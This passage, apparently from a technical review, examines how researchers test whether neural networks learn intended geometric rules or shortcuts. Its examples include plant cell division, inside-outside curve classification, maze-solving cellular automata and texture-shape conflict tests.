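An even simpler strategy would have worked on the unrotated shapes. Durrmeyer and colleagues generated all the cuboids and ellipsoids with their axes parallel to the axes of the image, and their description implies that the longest axis always lay along the same image axis. If so, a network could produce the target wall of Errera's rule for every shape in both families by always cutting across that image axis at the shape's midpoint, without comparing the lengths of the axes or the areas of possible walls. It would score 100% on both the training and test shapes, and testing more shapes generated the same way would not reveal that it was using this strategy. Always cutting across the image axis along which the shortest side lies would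 likewise give the target wall of the Anti-Hertwig rule.

The final networks probably did not use this constant answer. Durrmeyer and colleagues added the random rotations because a network trained without them was highly sensitive to orientation, and a constant answer would have produced large errors on the rotated training images. The pattern of mistakes in the test set, which is more informative here than the small gap, also counts against it. Cutting across a fixed axis would be correct even for cuboids that are nearly cubes, but the network trained on Errera's rule did badly on those. The mistakes do not rule out copying from rotated examples, since near-cubes that look alike can have walls at right angles to each other.

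Image classifiers can also reach perfect accuracy without learning the intended rule. In *Pointer Value Retrieval*, Zhang, Raghu and colleagues (2021) gave networks pictures of four handwritten digits arranged in a square. A top left digit of 0 to 3 pointed to the top right, 4 to 6 to the bottom left, and 7 to 9 to the bottom right. The correct answer was the digit in that position. Two standard network designs reached 100% accuracy on both the training pictures and new pictures made the same way.

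They then trained both designs on pictures that left out certain combinations. For example, the digits 1, 2 and 3 never appeared at the top right. The test pictures contained only the missing combinations. Every digit and every pointer value still occurred in training, so a network that had learned the pointer rule could have answered correctly. Training accuracy was again 100%, but test accuracy fell below chance. When the pointer was 0, the networks gave very low scores to the answers 1, 2 and 3, because those answers were never correct for that pointer in training.

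The researchers conclude that the networks were matching new pictures to similar training pictures instead of following the rule. This is well supported for the second set of networks but less certain for the first, which had seen all the combinations during training and may have learned something different. Perfect accuracy on new pictures from the full recipe does not show whether a network was matching pictures or following the rule.

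### How a large gap can arise with a rule

Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, analyse a setting in which a model can both learn a rule and memorise examples. People often conclude from a large gap between training and test accuracy that a network has memorised its examples instead of learning a rule. In this setting, each input is a list of random numbers, or a point in a space with many dimensions. The rule labels points +1 on one side of a flat boundary through the origin and −1 on the other. A fraction of the training points are labelled by coin toss instead. Farné and colleagues call these labels facts, because a model can only memorise them, as people memorise the capital of France. The model is not told which labels are facts.

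Farné and colleagues measure two errors. The memorisation error is the share of facts in the training set that the model gets wrong. The generalisation error is the share of new points on which the model disagrees with the rule. A model that followed the rule perfectly and memorised nothing would have a generalisation error of 0% and a memorisation error of 50%, because the facts are labelled by coin toss and half of those labels agree with the rule by chance.

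A linear model can't get both errors low because it has a single flat boundary, and moving that boundary to fit the facts takes it away from the rule. Models with spare capacity can do better. The main example is kernel regression, which is equivalent to an extremely wide network whose first layer keeps its random starting weights. It labels a new point by measuring the point's similarity to every training point, using a function called a kernel, and adding up the similarities, each multiplied by a learned weight.

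This is easiest to see in a kernel that adds a linear part, ρ, and a quadratic part, ρ², where ρ measures how closely two points line up. In 400 dimensions, ρ is about 1 when a point is compared with itself but typically around ±0.05 for two unrelated points. The quadratic part is about 1 for a training point compared with itself and about 0.0025 for two different points, so the model can use it to correct its answer at one training point with almost no effect anywhere else. In the linear part, small contributions from all the training points add up to an estimate of the rule. The model's answers can approach those of the rule even though it computes every answer by comparison with training points.

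In one example from Farné and colleagues, 10% of the labels are facts and there are about 2.2 training points per dimension. This is too little data to determine the rule exactly, and even the best possible method would have a generalisation error of 20.08%. They compare a linear model with two kernels, erf and ReLU, named after the functions they are built from. They also vary how training penalises errors (the loss) and how strongly it discourages large weights. With the square loss, the lowest generalisation error is 20.84% for all three models. With the hinge loss, it is 20.94% for the linear model, 20.68% for the erf kernel and 20.31% for the ReLU kernel.

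The models differ much more in how well they memorise. The linear model never gets both its memorisation error and its generalisation error reasonably low, and the erf kernel also has to trade one against the other. The ReLU kernel can get nearly all the facts right while its generalisation error stays low. With the square loss, a kernel whose linear and non-linear parts have about equal strength does better still, reproducing every training label, facts included, with the same generalisation error of 20.84%. Its accuracy is 100% on the training data and 79% on new points, a gap of 21 percentage points, but the best possible method would do less than one point better on new points. The errors on new points therefore come almost entirely from the shortage of data, and memorising the facts does not increase them.

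More data reduces these errors. For models trained with the square loss, the generalisation error eventually shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of training points per dimension, even if the model reproduces every fact. A gap between training and test accuracy can still remain if the test labels also include facts. Suppose half of all labels are coin tosses, and a model has learned the rule perfectly and memorised the training facts. It scores 100% on the training points but 75% on new ones, because new coin tosses can't be predicted. The 25-point gap is due to the random labels, since the model follows the rule on every new point.

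To test whether trained neural networks behave similarly, Farné and colleagues used photographs. The networks had to learn a rule for telling cats from dogs and memorize random labels for pictures of cars, which made up 1,228 of the 6,144 training pictures. The researchers trained each network, froze all but its last layer, and refitted that layer with different penalties on large weights. For a network with random, untrained features, the version best at telling new cats from dogs got many of the car labels wrong. Training a two-layer network reduced this conflict between the rule and the labels but didn't remove it. The best version of a four-layer network got every car label right. The experiment shows that an ordinary trained network can perform well on a rule while recalling every arbitrary label, though it doesn't show that depth alone made the difference.

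Computer-generated cells contain few facts that a network could only memorise, because the rule determines every wall. The choice between nearly equal walls in a near-cube comes close to being one. Observed divisions of real cells are more likely to include such facts. If chance affects where the wall forms in a real cell, a network could learn the rule and also memorise accidental features of the training cells, which would produce a gap. Researchers could check whether a network is capable of this by adding arbitrary walls to the training data. For example, they could give 40 of the 400 training cuboids a wall in a random direction, then measure how well the network reproduces those 40 walls, separately from its accuracy on new cuboids with correct walls.

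### Reading the two accuracies together

You can't tell how accurate a network is from the gap alone. A network that draws no wall in any cuboid scores 50% on both sets, so its gap is zero. The table is therefore based on the two accuracies. The test shapes are generated in the same way as the training shapes.

| Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Explanations that remain open |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | The network may compute the intended rule or a rival rule. It may also use a shortcut that works throughout the family, or blend the answers of similar training shapes. |
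| High | Low | The network may have memorised the training shapes and little else. It may also have learned the rule roughly from too few examples, or learned it well and memorised random labels too. |
| Low | Low | The network may be too small, or its training too short. The shapes may be ambiguous or their labels random, in which case even a network that had learned the rule would score badly. |
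| Low | High | The network may follow the rule despite errors in the training labels, with a test set whose labels are correct. The training images may also be harder than the test images, for example because only they are rotated, or a small test set may happen to contain easy shapes. |

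## Does success on one family of shapes carry over to others?

High accuracy on familiar kinds of shapes can have more than one explanation. Researchers can narrow these down by testing the network on shapes that differ from the training shapes in a known way.

### A ladder of held-out tests

The table lists five kinds of test, roughly from the weakest to the strongest.

| Test shapes | Example | A strategy that should fail |
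|---|---|---|
| New samples of the training family | New cuboids with an elongation from 1 to 3 | Looking up stored shapes |
| More complex shapes | Curves with up to 24 corners, after training on curves with up to 4 | Using features that only simple shapes have |
| Larger shapes | Mazes 201 cells wide, after training on mazes 9 cells wide | Using distances or counts that stay small in the training data |
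| A new family | Ellipsoids, after training on cuboids | Using a feature of one family, such as corners |
| A whole class left out | One type of embryo cell, after training on the other types | Learning a separate answer for each class |

The order is only rough, because the difficulty also depends on how far the new shapes are from the old ones. A class here is a group that occurs naturally in the data, and it often differs from the rest in several ways at once. (The type of embryo cell that Durrmeyer and colleagues left out was also the smallest on average, and accuracy on it improved once they rescaled all the cells to the same volume.)

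Aach, Goebbert and Jitsev (2021), in *Generalization over different cellular automata rules learned by a deep feed-forward neural network*, ran a series of increasingly difficult tests of this kind with cellular automata. These are grids of live and dead cells in which a fixed rule determines each cell's next state from its current state and the number of live cells around it. The network received a few consecutive states of a grid and had to infer the rule from them to predict the next state. Each experiment used 300 randomly generated rules for training, and the results are averages over five runs. The baseline accuracy was about 51%.

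When every rule counted only the eight nearest neighbours, the network predicted 98.5% of cells correctly from new starting grids. With a mixture of rules for neighbourhoods 3, 5 and 7 cells wide, it got 92.2%. Training accuracy fell by about as much, from 98.7% to 93.0%, so the drop reflects a harder task rather than a failure to generalise. Aach and colleagues then tested 30 new rules with the same three widths, and accuracy fell to 77.7%. On new rules with neighbourhoods 9 cells wide, it was 70.5%, although training accuracy was still close to 93%. When they left out width 7 instead of width 9, so that the missing width lay between familiar ones, accuracy was 77.5%, about the same as for new rules at familiar widths. Accuracy therefore fell further when the new width was outside the training range than when it was inside.

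### From cuboids to ellipsoids and back

Durrmeyer and colleagues also tested each of their four networks on the family missing from its training data. Both families have the same ranges of elongation, flatness and volume, so they differ mainly in their surfaces. A cuboid is flat everywhere except at its edges and corners, while an ellipsoid is curved everywhere.

For Errera's rule, accuracy was high whether a network was trained on ellipsoids and tested on cuboids or the reverse. For the Anti-Hertwig rule, which puts the wall at right angles to the shortest axis, average accuracy dropped on the unfamiliar family. The drop was larger for the network trained on ellipsoids.

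The P values below come from Wilcoxon tests comparing each network's accuracies on 50 cuboids with those on 50 ellipsoids. As before, the share of pairings is estimated from the P value.

| Trained on | Rule | P value | Pairings won by the family that was ahead | Family that was ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuboids | Errera | 0.000056 | about 73% | Not stated in the text |
| Ellipsoids | Errera | 0.58 | about 53% | No clear difference |
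| Cuboids | Anti-Hertwig | 3.6 × 10⁻¹⁵ | about 96% | Cuboids |
| Ellipsoids | Anti-Hertwig | 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁵ | about 96% | Ellipsoids |

The network trained on cuboids with Errera's rule had clearly different accuracies on the two families, but the P value doesn't show which was higher. Durrmeyer and colleagues describe the transfer as accurate without commenting on the difference. Transfer can be accurate despite such a difference. If a network scored between 97% and 98% on every cuboid and between 95% and 96% on every ellipsoid, its accuracy would be high on both families even though every cuboid score was higher than every ellipsoid score. The P values in the Anti-Hertwig rows are almost the same although one drop in accuracy was larger than the other, because the test uses only the order of the accuracies and those of the two families barely overlapped even with the smaller drop.

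These tests also don't separate how well a network transfers from how easy it is to score well on each family. A cleaner test would give the same set of ellipsoids to the network trained on cuboids and the network trained on ellipsoids, then compare their scores.

The failures are more informative than the successes. Both Anti-Hertwig networks had passed their within-family tests with no significant train-test gap, and only the test on the other family revealed that they were computing something other than the rule. Durrmeyer and colleagues infer from the unequal drops that the two networks relied on different features, and pictures of the failed divisions, which show walls running from corner to corner, support this. The success with Errera's rule is evidence that the network did not rely on a cue found only in cuboids or only in ellipsoids. But the two families are similar. Both are symmetric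 about three planes through the centre, and in both the correct wall cuts straight across the longest axis. Each result also comes from a single network, and the copies of BERT described earlier show how much networks that agree on familiar examples can differ on unfamiliar ones.

Durrmeyer and colleagues next trained one network per rule on a mixture of cuboids and ellipsoids. Each was about as accurate as the specialised networks on their own families, or slightly less, and consistently more accurate than them on unfamiliar shapes. The P values for the mixed networks, which appear to compare their accuracies on the two families, were 0.003 for Errera's rule and 0.12 for the Anti-Hertwig rule. If that reading is right, the mixed Errera network did better on one family than the other even though it had trained on both, so a difference in accuracy between families needn't be a failure of transfer.

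The mixed networks show that one network can give good answers for both families. Durrmeyer and colleagues take this as confirmation that a single network can capture a common geometrical rule, but the network could instead be recognising each family by whether its shapes have corners and treating the two differently. Since both families were in the training data, this is a within-family test for a broader family, and it belongs on the lowest rung of the ladder.

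A third family would help to settle this. One candidate is the superellipsoid, the solid bounded by

|*x*/*a*|ⁿ + |*y*/*b*|ⁿ + |*z*/*c*|ⁿ = 1.

A superellipsoid with exponent *n* is an ellipsoid when *n* is 2 and approaches a cuboid as *n* grows. If a network trained on both families has found one rule for them, it should also correctly divide the rounded boxes at *n* = 4, whereas a network with a separate method for each family might divide them incorrectly.

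### Two ways to tell inside from outside

The inside-outside task allows a sharper test, because Villalobos and colleagues knew exact methods for solving it and could check whether a network had learned one. Each image contains a single closed curve that runs only horizontally and vertically, never crosses or touches itself, and stays clear of the image border. Every pixel off the curve is either inside or outside it, so ambiguity can't explain a failure. A network also can't succeed by storing every curve, since there are more than 10⁴⁷ possible curves even in a 32-by-32 image.

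One method is to draw a horizontal ray from a pixel to the edge of the image and count how many times it crosses the curve. Each crossing takes the ray from inside to outside, or back, and the ray ends outside. So the pixel is inside if the number of crossings is odd and outside if it is even.

The difficulty is that a ray can run along a stretch of the curve without crossing it. Villalobos and colleagues deal with this by comparing the ray's row with the row just below. They count the columns in which both rows have a curve pixel. If *X* is 1 on the curve and 0 elsewhere, the count for the pixel in row *i* and column *j* is

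count(*i*, *j*) = sum over all columns *v* ≥ *j* of *X*(*i*, *v*) × *X*(*i* + 1, *v*).

The curve adds 1 to the count where it comes down from above, runs along the ray and leaves below. It adds 2 where it comes up from below, runs along the ray and goes back down, and 0 where it comes from above and goes back up. A crossing therefore always adds an odd number and a touch without a crossing adds an even one, so the count is odd exactly when the pixel is inside.

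A small network can carry out these steps. Its first layer computes the products, and the next layers add them along each row. Villalobos and colleagues do the adding with dilated convolutions, which are filters that sample pixels at spaced-out positions. The spacing doubles from layer to layer, so about log₂ *N* layers are enough to cover an image *N* pixels wide. The last two layers work out whether the count is odd or even, using groups of three units that together give 1 when the count equals a particular even number and 0 for any other whole number. That takes about 3*N*/2 units, or roughly 60 for an image 42 pixels wide.

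The other method is colouring, which drawing programs use to fill a region:

1. Mark every pixel on the image border as outside.
2. Spread the mark from each marked pixel to its neighbours.
3. Erase the mark from any pixel that lies on the curve.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes. Any unmarked pixel off the curve is inside.

Colouring suits a recurrent network, which applies the same layer repeatedly and feeds each result back in. Each step needs only a pixel and its immediate neighbours, and repeating the step carries information across the image. Villalobos and colleagues prove that a convolutional LSTM, a recurrent network with a memory at every pixel, can do the colouring with a single 3-by-3 filter, whatever the size of the image. An even simpler network with one unit per pixel is enough. Each unit adds up the marks around it and, if its pixel lies on the curve, subtracts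 enough to cancel them all. It switches on if the result is above a threshold.

These networks were right on every image when their weights were set by hand. So if a trained network of one of these designs fails, it can't be because the design is incapable of the task.

### Networks that solved only familiar curves

Villalobos and colleagues wrote programs that draw three families of curves in 42-by-42 images:

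- **Polar** curves join a number of corners placed at random angles and distances around a centre. There are five versions, with at most 4, 9, 14, 19 or 24 corners.
- **Spiral** curves outline a winding corridor, which grows by random turns until no space is left.
- **Digs** curves start as a rectangle, into which the program cuts between 1 and 10 trenches of random depth and width.

Each dataset had 95,000 training, 5,000 validation and 10,000 test images. Each validation or test image had to have at least a quarter of its curve pixels in different places from those of every training image, which makes near-copies unlikely.

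Three of the five designs labelled nearly every new Polar image perfectly. The other two, which matched the proofs most closely, did much worse. One was a network whose filters span a whole row, as the crossing method requires, and the other was a single convolutional LSTM that starts with the border marked as outside, as the colouring method requires. They had no train-test gap, but only because their training accuracy was as low as their test accuracy. Villalobos and colleagues attribute this to optimisation, meaning that training didn't find the good weights that exist. Stacking a second LSTM on the first solved the problem within the Polar family, although the proof shows that one is enough. They suggest that the extra weights give training more routes to a good solution.

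Not all of the successful designs passed the next test. Networks trained on Polar curves with few corners failed on those with more. Only networks trained on the version with up to 24 corners handled all five versions.

All the tested designs failed on new families of shapes. The table gives the share of images with every pixel correct for one of them, a two-layer LSTM that started without any marks on the border.

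| Trained on | Tested on Polar | Tested on Spiral | Tested on Digs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polar | 99% | 31% | 58% |
| Spiral | 56% | 99% | 14% |
| Polar and Spiral | 99% | 99% | 28% |

The bottom row should worry anyone who relies on within-family tests. This network solved new curves from two very different families almost perfectly, and still got 72% of the Digs images wrong. (The score is strict, so some of those images may have had only a few wrong pixels.)

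A more varied training set can lower accuracy. Adding Spiral curves to the training data cut the share of correct Digs images from 58% to 28%, and a UNet also did better on Digs when trained on Polar alone than on Polar and Spiral together. When a network with dilated convolutions was trained on both families, its accuracy on unseen images from those families fell by more than 6 percentage points, even though its training accuracy was close to 100%. Penalising large weights, a standard remedy for overfitting, didn't help.

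But the drop from 58% to 28% may partly be luck. Villalobos and colleagues trained several thousand networks per dataset and reported the one with the best validation accuracy. The validation images came from the training families, so this selection couldn't separate networks that did equally well on familiar curves but differed on Digs.

To find out what the network with dilated convolutions had learned, Villalobos and colleagues collected the nine test images that most activated each unit they examined. A unit in the second layer responded to parallel lines close together, and one in the sixth layer responded to the empty space in the middle of a spiral. Features like these help with Polar and Spiral curves, but neither exact method uses them.

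They also recorded the outputs of a two-layer LSTM after each repetition. This version started with the border marked as outside and spread the mark inwards. But it also spread the mark from the curve itself, in both directions, so it hadn't learned to stop at the curve. No local step could spread the mark from the curve correctly, because nothing near a short piece of curve shows which side is outside. That information has to come from the border.

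*Can neural networks extrapolate?* (2022) reports a similar failure in a separate experiment. A UNet learned to fill in the outlines of connected shapes with almost 100% accuracy, but failed on outlines that were too unlike its training shapes. In one complicated example, the prediction and the correct answer overlapped on only 51% of their combined area. The paper explains this with a theorem by Pedro Domingos, under which a network trained by gradient descent (the step-by-step weight adjustment described at the start) in effect compares each new input with all its training examples. It concludes that such a network can only interpolate between those examples.

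The theorem alone doesn't support such a strong conclusion, because it doesn't specify what the network treats as similar. Two images that look quite different can count as similar if the same procedure solves both. The kernel models of Farné and colleagues also work by comparing inputs with training points, and their outputs can approach those of a rule. Villalobos and colleagues' own later experiments, which used the same kind of training, are a more direct counterexample.

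### Training on small images

These experiments used a new, fourth family of curves called Random Walk. The program that draws them starts at a random pixel and keeps moving in a random permitted direction, backing out of dead ends, until it returns to the start. Two recurrent designs, the two-layer LSTM and a simpler recurrent network, were trained on these curves at seven image sizes from 8-by-8 to 42-by-42. During training, the networks repeated their step between 5 and 60 times. The test images were the original 42-by-42 Polar, Spiral and Digs curves, so the networks trained on smaller images faced both new families and a larger size.

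The LSTM did best after training on 18-by-18 images, and the simpler network did best after training on 14-by-14 images. With that training, both labelled at least 80% of the images in every family perfectly. But when trained on 42-by-42 Random Walk curves, the LSTM got less than 40% right on Spiral and Digs.

The LSTM trained on large Random Walk images failed too, so the new family wasn't enough by itself. Villalobos and colleagues attribute the benefit of small images to the number of repetitions, since colouring a small image takes few. Training compares only the final output with the right answer, so the algorithm has to trace an error back through every repetition to find out how to change the weights, and this works badly when there are many. To check this explanation, the researchers kept the image size fixed and raised the number of repetitions in training, and both networks stopped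 generalising. Greater variety can't explain the benefit, because small images have room for fewer different curves. Very small images don't have enough different curves to learn from.

The step-by-step outputs of the LSTM trained on 18-by-18 images look like colouring. The outside region grows inwards from the border and stops at the curve. The network's internal computation differs from that of the hand-built version. Its first layer already seems to solve the problem, so the second adds little.

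The 80% figure is probably a little optimistic, because Villalobos and colleagues picked the best image sizes using results on the three test families. More importantly, a network that coloured correctly and had enough repetitions would get every image right. This one still got up to a fifth of the images in a family wrong, and allowing more than 60 repetitions didn't help. It seems to have learned a good approximation of the colouring step that still fails in some cases.

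Villalobos and colleagues got even better results in another experiment, where they gave the simpler network the right answer after every repetition. A single colouring step depends on whether a few pixels carry a mark and whether the central pixel lies on the curve, so there are only 64 possible cases. About 40% of training runs learned all of them without error. When a network trained this way on fewer than 1,000 examples was applied repeatedly, it labelled over 99% of the images in every family perfectly. This approach needs someone who already knows the method, so it would not help discover an unknown rule of cell division. But it shows that the hard part was finding the right step from final answers alone.

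### Beyond the training size

Newer recurrent networks have generalized to much larger problems. Etcheverry, Miotti and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning with Neural Cellular Automata*, trained networks to find the path through a maze, where the layout of the walls determines the answer. A neural cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all run the same small network, and each cell can read only its immediate neighbors. To solve a larger maze, a researcher adds more cells and runs them for longer, without changing any weights.

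They trained on 9-by-9 mazes and compared the results with DeepThink, an earlier recurrent network that has 784,000 weights to the automaton's 10,000.

| Maze size | Neural cellular automaton | DeepThink |
|---|---|---|
| 13 × 13 | 100% | 99.9% |
| 59 × 59 | 100% | 97.3% |
| 201 × 201 | 100% | 74.0% |

The largest mazes have about 500 times as many cells as the training mazes, and the automaton ran for 13,000 steps on them. Its activity spreads like colouring along all the paths at once, and waves then travel back from the dead ends, erasing everything but the solution.

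Etcheverry and colleagues found that this result depended on how they trained the network as well as on its purely local design. They saved grids the network had already worked on and reused them as starting points, so that it trained on states that arise only late in a long run. They also added noise, damaged parts of the grid and swapped the target, which trained the network to recover from errors. Villalobos and colleagues had avoided long runs by using small images. Replaying saved grids instead trains a network for long runs while keeping each training chain short.

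Success on longer routes doesn't guarantee success in larger mazes. Another maze solver, the network in *Continuous Thought Machines* (2025), was trained on 39-by-39 mazes to output routes of up to 100 steps. When the researchers applied it repeatedly, it handled longer routes in mazes of the same size almost perfectly, but its accuracy tapered off in 99-by-99 mazes.

*How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* (He and Wu, 2027) offers an explanation of why some learned rules carry over to any size. The paper deals with strings of symbols, but its argument also applies to images. Suppose a learner has to repeat a string backwards. If it stores each symbol under its position, a string of 50 symbols contains positions that never came up in training on strings of 40. He and Wu call position a coordinate, meaning a quantity that keeps taking new values as the input grows. They prove that for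 any learner that reads a coordinate while answering, another learner behaves identically on all the training inputs but gives a different answer on some longer input, so the training data can't determine which of the two a researcher gets.

The alternative is to read only whether two things are the same, which He and Wu call a coincidence. The answer is either yes or no at every size. A learner that reads only coincidences and has a limited number of internal states can encounter only a limited number of situations, so training on short inputs can cover them all. He and Wu built such a network, trained it on strings of at most five symbols and then enlarged its memory. It reversed a string of a million symbols without an error. However, they designed the memory by hand, and the network learned only how to control it. The experiment shows what happens when a network has no access to positions,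 but it doesn't show that ordinary training would lead a network to ignore them.

Colouring fits this account well. Each step depends on whether a neighbour carries a mark and whether the pixel lies on the curve, and the 64 cases are the same in an image of any size. The crossing network described above doesn't fit, because it uses a count that can grow with the image, and it needs extra units for every new value. This may help explain why Villalobos and colleagues got general solutions only from recurrent networks. They leave open whether some change in training could lead a network without recurrence to learn the crossing method.

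Errera's rule looks harder to learn in a form that works at any size, because areas and volumes keep taking new values as cells grow. The UNet in the cell-division study makes a single pass through a fixed number of layers, so it can't run for longer on a larger cell. In one of their embryo experiments, Durrmeyer and colleagues avoided this problem by rescaling every cell to a standard volume, which removes size from the input.

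## Which cue or which rule produced the right answers?

A network that answers correctly on new shapes, even from several families, may still be using a shortcut or a rival rule instead of the intended rule. Researchers can often remove a shortcut from a shape without changing the right answer, but they can't remove a rival rule that way, so they have to find shapes for which it and the intended rule give different answers.

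### Position and orientation

Moving a cell within its image shouldn't affect the wall, and turning the cell should turn the wall by the same amount. A researcher can therefore test for these two shortcuts without knowing where the wall belongs, by giving the network the same shape twice and moving or turning it the second time.

Durrmeyer and colleagues ran this test for position. Their images differed in size, so they added empty voxels, called padding, around the smaller ones. When they varied the padding around 400 cuboids, the standard UNet's accuracy changed for nearly all of them. A Wilcoxon test gave a P value of 3.06 × 10⁻⁶⁷. In the paired version of this test, which compares each shape with itself, the smallest possible value for 400 shapes is 2.73 × 10⁻⁶⁷, which occurs only if every accuracy changes in the same direction. The reported value is so close to this minimum that accuracy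 can have changed in the opposite direction for at most about five cuboids.

The cause is how the network treats the edge of the image. A convolution, the basic operation of a UNet, computes each voxel's new value from its neighbours and usually adds a constant. The network fills in missing neighbours at the edge with zeros. The added constant shifts the empty background away from zero, so the background differs from the zeros past the edge, and the edge becomes detectable from the second convolution onwards.

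Durrmeyer and colleagues illustrate this with a filter that takes the difference between horizontal neighbours and adds 2. Suppose it subtracts each pixel's left neighbour from that pixel, and the object is two pixels wide, with value 1 on a background of 0. After two rounds, the object's pixels have the values 3 and 1 if it is away from the left edge, but 5 and 1 if it touches it. The edge's effect spreads one pixel further into the image with each additional round.

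To fix this, Durrmeyer and colleagues passed a mask of the mother cell through the whole network and reset everything outside the cell to zero after each operation. In the example, the object's pixels then come out as 5 and 1 wherever the object lies. With this "masked-UNet", which they used for all the later experiments, the P value for padding rose to 0.044. That is still just below 0.05, but a paired test on 400 shapes can detect tiny changes, and they describe the sensitivity as almost completely abolished. The shrinking stages are a likely source of the remaining sensitivity, because they merge voxels in fixed blocks, and moving a cell by one voxel changes which voxels share a block.

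The test for orientation gave a similar result. When Durrmeyer and colleagues rotated the shapes, a network trained only on cells aligned with the image axes lost accuracy. The P value was 2.73 × 10⁻⁶⁷, so the network did worse on every one of the 400. After training with random rotations, the P value was 0.026.

Masking removes information about the image edge from the network's input, whatever the training data. Random rotation leaves the network able to respond to the image axes, but relying on them increases its error during training. A network trained this way can still fail on a particular shape, as it did on the long cuboid at one angle.

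### The scar of the old wall

A third shortcut came from how Durrmeyer and colleagues reconstructed their real cells. They had to preserve the embryos chemically before imaging, so they couldn't watch a cell divide. Instead, they identified pairs of sister cells and joined each pair to rebuild the mother cell. The wall between the sisters could leave a trace on the rebuilt cell, either a scar on the surface or a change in its overall shape.

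The network's accuracy on one-cell embryos was so high that the researchers became suspicious. The cell is symmetric about its axis, so infinitely many lengthwise walls are equally good, and its shape doesn't determine which one it used. A network that found the axis but had to guess the direction around it would average about 75%, as on the flat disc discussed earlier.

An ordinary held-out test could not have exposed the problem, because the test cells had been rebuilt in the same way as the training cells. Test data from another source may not expose such a problem either. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, a study of networks that diagnose the disease from chest X-rays, warns that outside test data can contain the same shortcuts.

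Durrmeyer and colleagues therefore tested the networks on native cells, which had not yet divided and so carried no trace of a wall. For each stage and region of the embryo, they used the best of their ten trained networks and rescaled the native cells to the same average volume as the rebuilt ones. They had no true wall to compare with the predictions, but divisions at most of these stages follow a regular pattern, so they rated each prediction by eye as 0 (incorrect), 1 (noisy or partly correct) or 2 (correct).

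The networks made many wrong predictions for native one-cell and two-cell embryos, although they had done well on the rebuilt cells. Rebuilt one-cell embryos had the same overall shape as native ones, which suggests that the surface scar was the main cue. Rebuilt cells from the two-cell stage were more elongated and less flat than native ones, so the cue at that stage may have been a deformation. At all later stages, including the four regions of the 16-cell embryo, predictions for native and rebuilt cells were consistent.

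This is good evidence that the later results don't depend on the scar. The one-cell result is harder to interpret. The network may have learned that the wall runs lengthwise and used the scar only to choose among equally good walls. Without the scar, it would have had no way to choose, and earlier examples showed that networks tend to blend valid walls when they can't choose between them. So the failure shows that the scar contributed to the high accuracy, but it doesn't show that the network had learned nothing else about these cells.

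### Removing a cue or setting it against the rule

*Diagnosing Shape-Prior Shortcuts in Long-Range Single-Shot Fringe Projection Profilometry* (Haroon, Lakshman and colleagues, 2026) also tested a UNet by removing a cue. The network estimated depth from a single photograph of an object with stripes projected onto it. The way the stripes shift in the photograph depends on the distance to each point of the surface. The network's average error on objects kept out of training was 14.5 mm, for objects about 80 mm deep.

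The network could have inferred depth from the stripes, or it could have recognised outlines and filled in a typical depth. To find out which, Haroon and colleagues gave it a featureless flat plane with the stripes intact. Over most of the plane, the output was close to the value for empty background. They concluded that the network relied on outlines, and two checks inside the network supported this.

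The flat plane is a weaker test than it looks. During training, Haroon and colleagues rescaled each object's depths so that its nearest point was 0 and its farthest was 1, and the background was also 0. A plane facing the camera has only one depth, so this scale gives it no definite value, and an output near 0 is not clearly wrong. A tilted plane would have been a better test, because its depth runs from 0 to 1 and only the stripes show how the depth changes across it.

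Haroon, Fleming and Li (2026) followed up in *Repairing Shape-Prior Shortcuts in Long-Range Single-Shot Fringe Projection Profilometry* by changing the design so that the network outputs the position within a stripe and a fixed formula converts this to depth. Like masking, this was meant to prevent the network from using the shortcut. The error fell to 4.46 mm. Part of the improvement may come from the new network also receiving the number of the stripe at each pixel, which a single photograph can't supply.

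Another approach is to keep both cues and test the learner on an item where they disagree. In the simplest case, Dasgupta and colleagues leave the purple diamond out of the "dax" and "fep" experiment. Colour and shape then predict the name equally well, so the learner's answer for the green circle shows which cue it relies on.

In *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to name four shapes, each usually paired with its own texture. A convolutional network named the shape correctly in 89% of new images in which shape and texture were paired as in training, but in only 5.6% of those in which they conflicted. A small transformer scored 100% and 3.8%. Guessing would have given 25%. On the conflicting images, the networks followed the texture in 88% and 94% of their answers, respectively.

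The researchers then varied how often the texture matched the label. They used handwritten digits and trained a simple classifier on ten fixed representations of the images, most taken from existing networks. The figures are averages.

| Texture matched the digit in training | Accuracy on matching images | Accuracy on conflicting images | Conflicting images classified by texture |
|---|---|---|---|
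| 10% of the time (chance) | 62% | 59% | 5% |
| 50% | 86% | 51% | 17% |
| 75% | 91% | 38% | 31% |
| 100% | 99% | 0.5% | 98% |

Accuracy on matching images rose as accuracy on conflicting images fell. Choosing a classifier by its score on new images of the usual kind would therefore have selected the one that had learned least about digits.

Weakening the link between texture and label early in training helped, but the benefit didn't last. In an experiment with photographs, networks were first trained on images whose texture predicted the label no better than chance. They then correctly classified 31% of images in which texture and label conflicted. This fell to 5% after one more pass through training data in which texture was a reliable cue, and to zero after 48 passes.

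A conflict test can also make a network look worse than it is. Park and colleagues tested classifiers on fixed networks after training on photographs in which a texture always matched the object. The classifiers were right on 11% of images where the texture conflicted with the object but on 36% when the texture was removed, so they had learned something about the objects that the texture overrode. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) argues more generally that conflict tests measure which cue wins when the cues disagree, rather than how much ordinary recognition depends on each. The test images must also separate the cues properly. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) criticises a well-known set of test images because the "texture" taken from one object also carried its colours and parts of its outline.

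In a conflict test for the plant cells, a researcher could erase the scar from a rebuilt one-cell embryo, draw a similar one a quarter of the way around, and see whether the predicted wall moved with it. Accuracy is already known to be lower in the native cells, where the scar is absent. If the predicted wall followed the false scar, that would show directly that the network was using the scar.

### Is the dot inside the curve?

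A shape's local and overall geometry can also provide conflicting cues. In *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks*, Baker, Garrigan and colleagues (2023) describe earlier experiments with networks trained to tell squares from circles. The networks classified a square as a circle if its sides consisted of small curved pieces, and a circle as a square if it consisted of small corners. Zhou, Zheng and Zhao (2025) point out in *TopoPerception* that local curvature is enough to tell ordinary circles from squares, so a network can succeed at that task without using the overall shape.

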